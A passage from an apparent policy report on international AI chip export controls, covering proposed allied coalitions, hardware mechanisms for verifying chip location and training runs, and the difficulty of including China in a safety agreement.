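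Just Security argues that matching controls would make the American extraterritorial rule unnecessary and so remove China's basis for using its counter-rules against companies such as ASML. This argument is only partly convincing, because Decree 834 might also cover a company that refuses a sale under its own country's law.

The proposed scope is a bigger problem because the article would limit China's production of ordinary chips as well as advanced ones, and the Dutch and Japanese governments did not regard ordinary chips as a threat in 2023. CoCom's members enforced their embargo better after they shortened the list of restricted goods in 1954. The new body's voting rules are still undecided, and they would affect how long its list is. If every member had a veto, the Netherlands could keep the list narrow, but if Washington decided alone, the new body would add little to the MATCH Act.

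#### Chips in return for safeguards

Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would not sell large quantities of advanced chips to a state unless a proposed agency had found that its regulation of AI met common safeguards. The NPT restricts nuclear exports in a similar way. Belfield expects some states to resent the division between those allowed the chips and those denied them, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as possible objectors. The agency does not exist, and the United States has since negotiated chip sales to each of the two countries separately.

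The allied partnership would pool the cost of training the most advanced models, which Belfield expected to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay for different levels of access. Belfield considers governing it by unanimity, equal votes or votes weighted by contribution, but thinks Washington would reject all three for fear of deadlock or of being outvoted. Allies could threaten to leave and build their own project with Dutch machines and East Asian chips, but the threat is weak because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection. Belfield rates the partnership as safer and more legitimate than a corporate or purely national project, but less feasible than either. Allies would want written guarantees of access, since the American order to Anthropic in June 2026 cut off Pax Silica partners along with everyone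 else.

#### Wassenaar with inspections

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a regime that borrows shared control lists, national licensing and the exchange of information about refused sales from the Wassenaar Arrangement. Unlike Wassenaar, it would not be voluntary, because they think the rewards for breaking an agreement on advanced AI would be too great. It would also add production quotas, a chip registry and inspections.

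The G7, the OECD and the UN have been suggested as possible parent bodies for a coalition, but Taiwan belongs to none of them. South Korea is outside the G7, and the Netherlands takes part there only through the EU. In the UN, Russia and China could obstruct decisions, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement. A separate group of chip-producing states would avoid both the membership gaps and the obstruction, though it would have less claim to speak for countries that only buy chips.

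### What hardware could verify

CoCom had to rely on exporters' own reports, but timed signals, described in the section on AI chips, can provide some evidence of where a chip is. For example, if a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server and so cannot be in mainland China. A slower response proves much less, since a busy network also causes delays.

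The Chip Security Act would make such checks possible on a large scale. The December defense bill includes it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the version that a House committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Options included timed signals and "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so an owner could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive.

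The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Ansari cites an estimate that a software-based system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

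Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compared five kinds of location check. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) reports that only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In the team's simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. The researchers still recommend inspections as a follow-up and warn that timed signals have serious limitations.

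Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in its declared location, such as Singapore, could be serving either an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A suspicious signal is also useful only if someone investigates it. BIS has very few resources for this, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and it needs the host government's permission to enter a data centre. Location checks could reduce the number of sites that partners such as Malaysia have to inspect, but would not replace those partners.

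A safety agreement would have to verify much more than location. Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives the ratings for those that matter most to a coalition.

| What members want to know or control | Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a chip is in the declared country | Timed signals | Near-term; a tamper-resistant version needs research |
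| How many chips a site holds | Registry and inspections | Registry near-term; inspections usable now |
| Whether a provider is hosting a large training run | Billing records and analysis of power and network use | Usable now if the provider cooperates |
| How much computation a chip has done | Meter built into the chip | Needs research |
| How a developer trained a model | Cryptographic record of the training | Needs research |
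| Whether several governments have approved a run | Shared digital keys that start the chips | Speculative; no prototype |

The least mature mechanisms are mostly the ones a treaty would need. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and four more years to deploy them widely. If work had started in April 2026, they would come into wide use between late 2031 and spring 2034. Chip production might stop being concentrated in a few allied countries by about 2032 on Ansari's pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on the optimistic ones. After that, the coalition could not insist on the new hardware. The maturity ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret or commercial projects may be further along.

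Chips probably do not need perfect protection against tampering. A state laboratory could open and alter a few chips but would struggle to alter thousands, and inspectors could check for signs of tampering. Remote off-switches face a political obstacle because few importing countries would let the United States disable their data centres, and nobody has worked out in detail how several governments could share that power.

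### Agreements that need China

An agreement to limit dangerous AI training would leave a large gap if China stayed out, but most of these coalitions aim to keep advanced technology from China. Belfield thinks an international AI agency would probably start without China. The obstacles to Chinese membership include general hostility between the US and China, American fear of espionage, and Chinese anger over the coalition's chip controls.

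Exclusion could also weaken verification. The coalition can build meters and location checks only into chips that its own companies make. As Chinese developers move to Huawei's chips, more of their computing runs on hardware that no foreign government helped to design. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study that found very strict export controls can speed up a rival's own innovation. Beijing might see limits on training as another attempt to preserve the American lead.

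Belfield argues the opposite, that countries controlling the chips can offer China access in return for safeguards. Current controls deny China the most advanced chips regardless of how it regulates AI, whereas the Secure Chips Agreement would let a state regain access by complying. A joint allied project could also reassure China, because partners would have to tell one another when a training run was due to start and how large it would be, and could pass some of that information on to China. A surprise attack would also be harder to plan in secret if several governments had to agree to it.

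The Cold War partly supports this view. In 1988 the United States created an agency to conduct inspections under its missile treaty with the Soviet Union, while CoCom was still restricting Soviet purchases. But the Soviet Union already had the missiles that the treaty limited. An AI agreement would have to count the same chips that the coalition was withholding, so China would accept limits from a weaker position. Such agreements can also break down over unrelated conflicts. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

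Export controls give a coalition leverage only if it can credibly promise to relax them. When the US government approved sales of H200 chips to China, it asked for a share of the revenue rather than inspections. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that the sales help Chinese companies train advanced models for now but have not changed China's drive to replace American chips. The AI Overwatch Act's ban on sales of Blackwell-class chips might reassure allies, but while the ban lasted, the president could not offer those chips in a safety agreement. Congress could exempt sales if China accepted inspections, but allies would then need a say in what counted as compliance.
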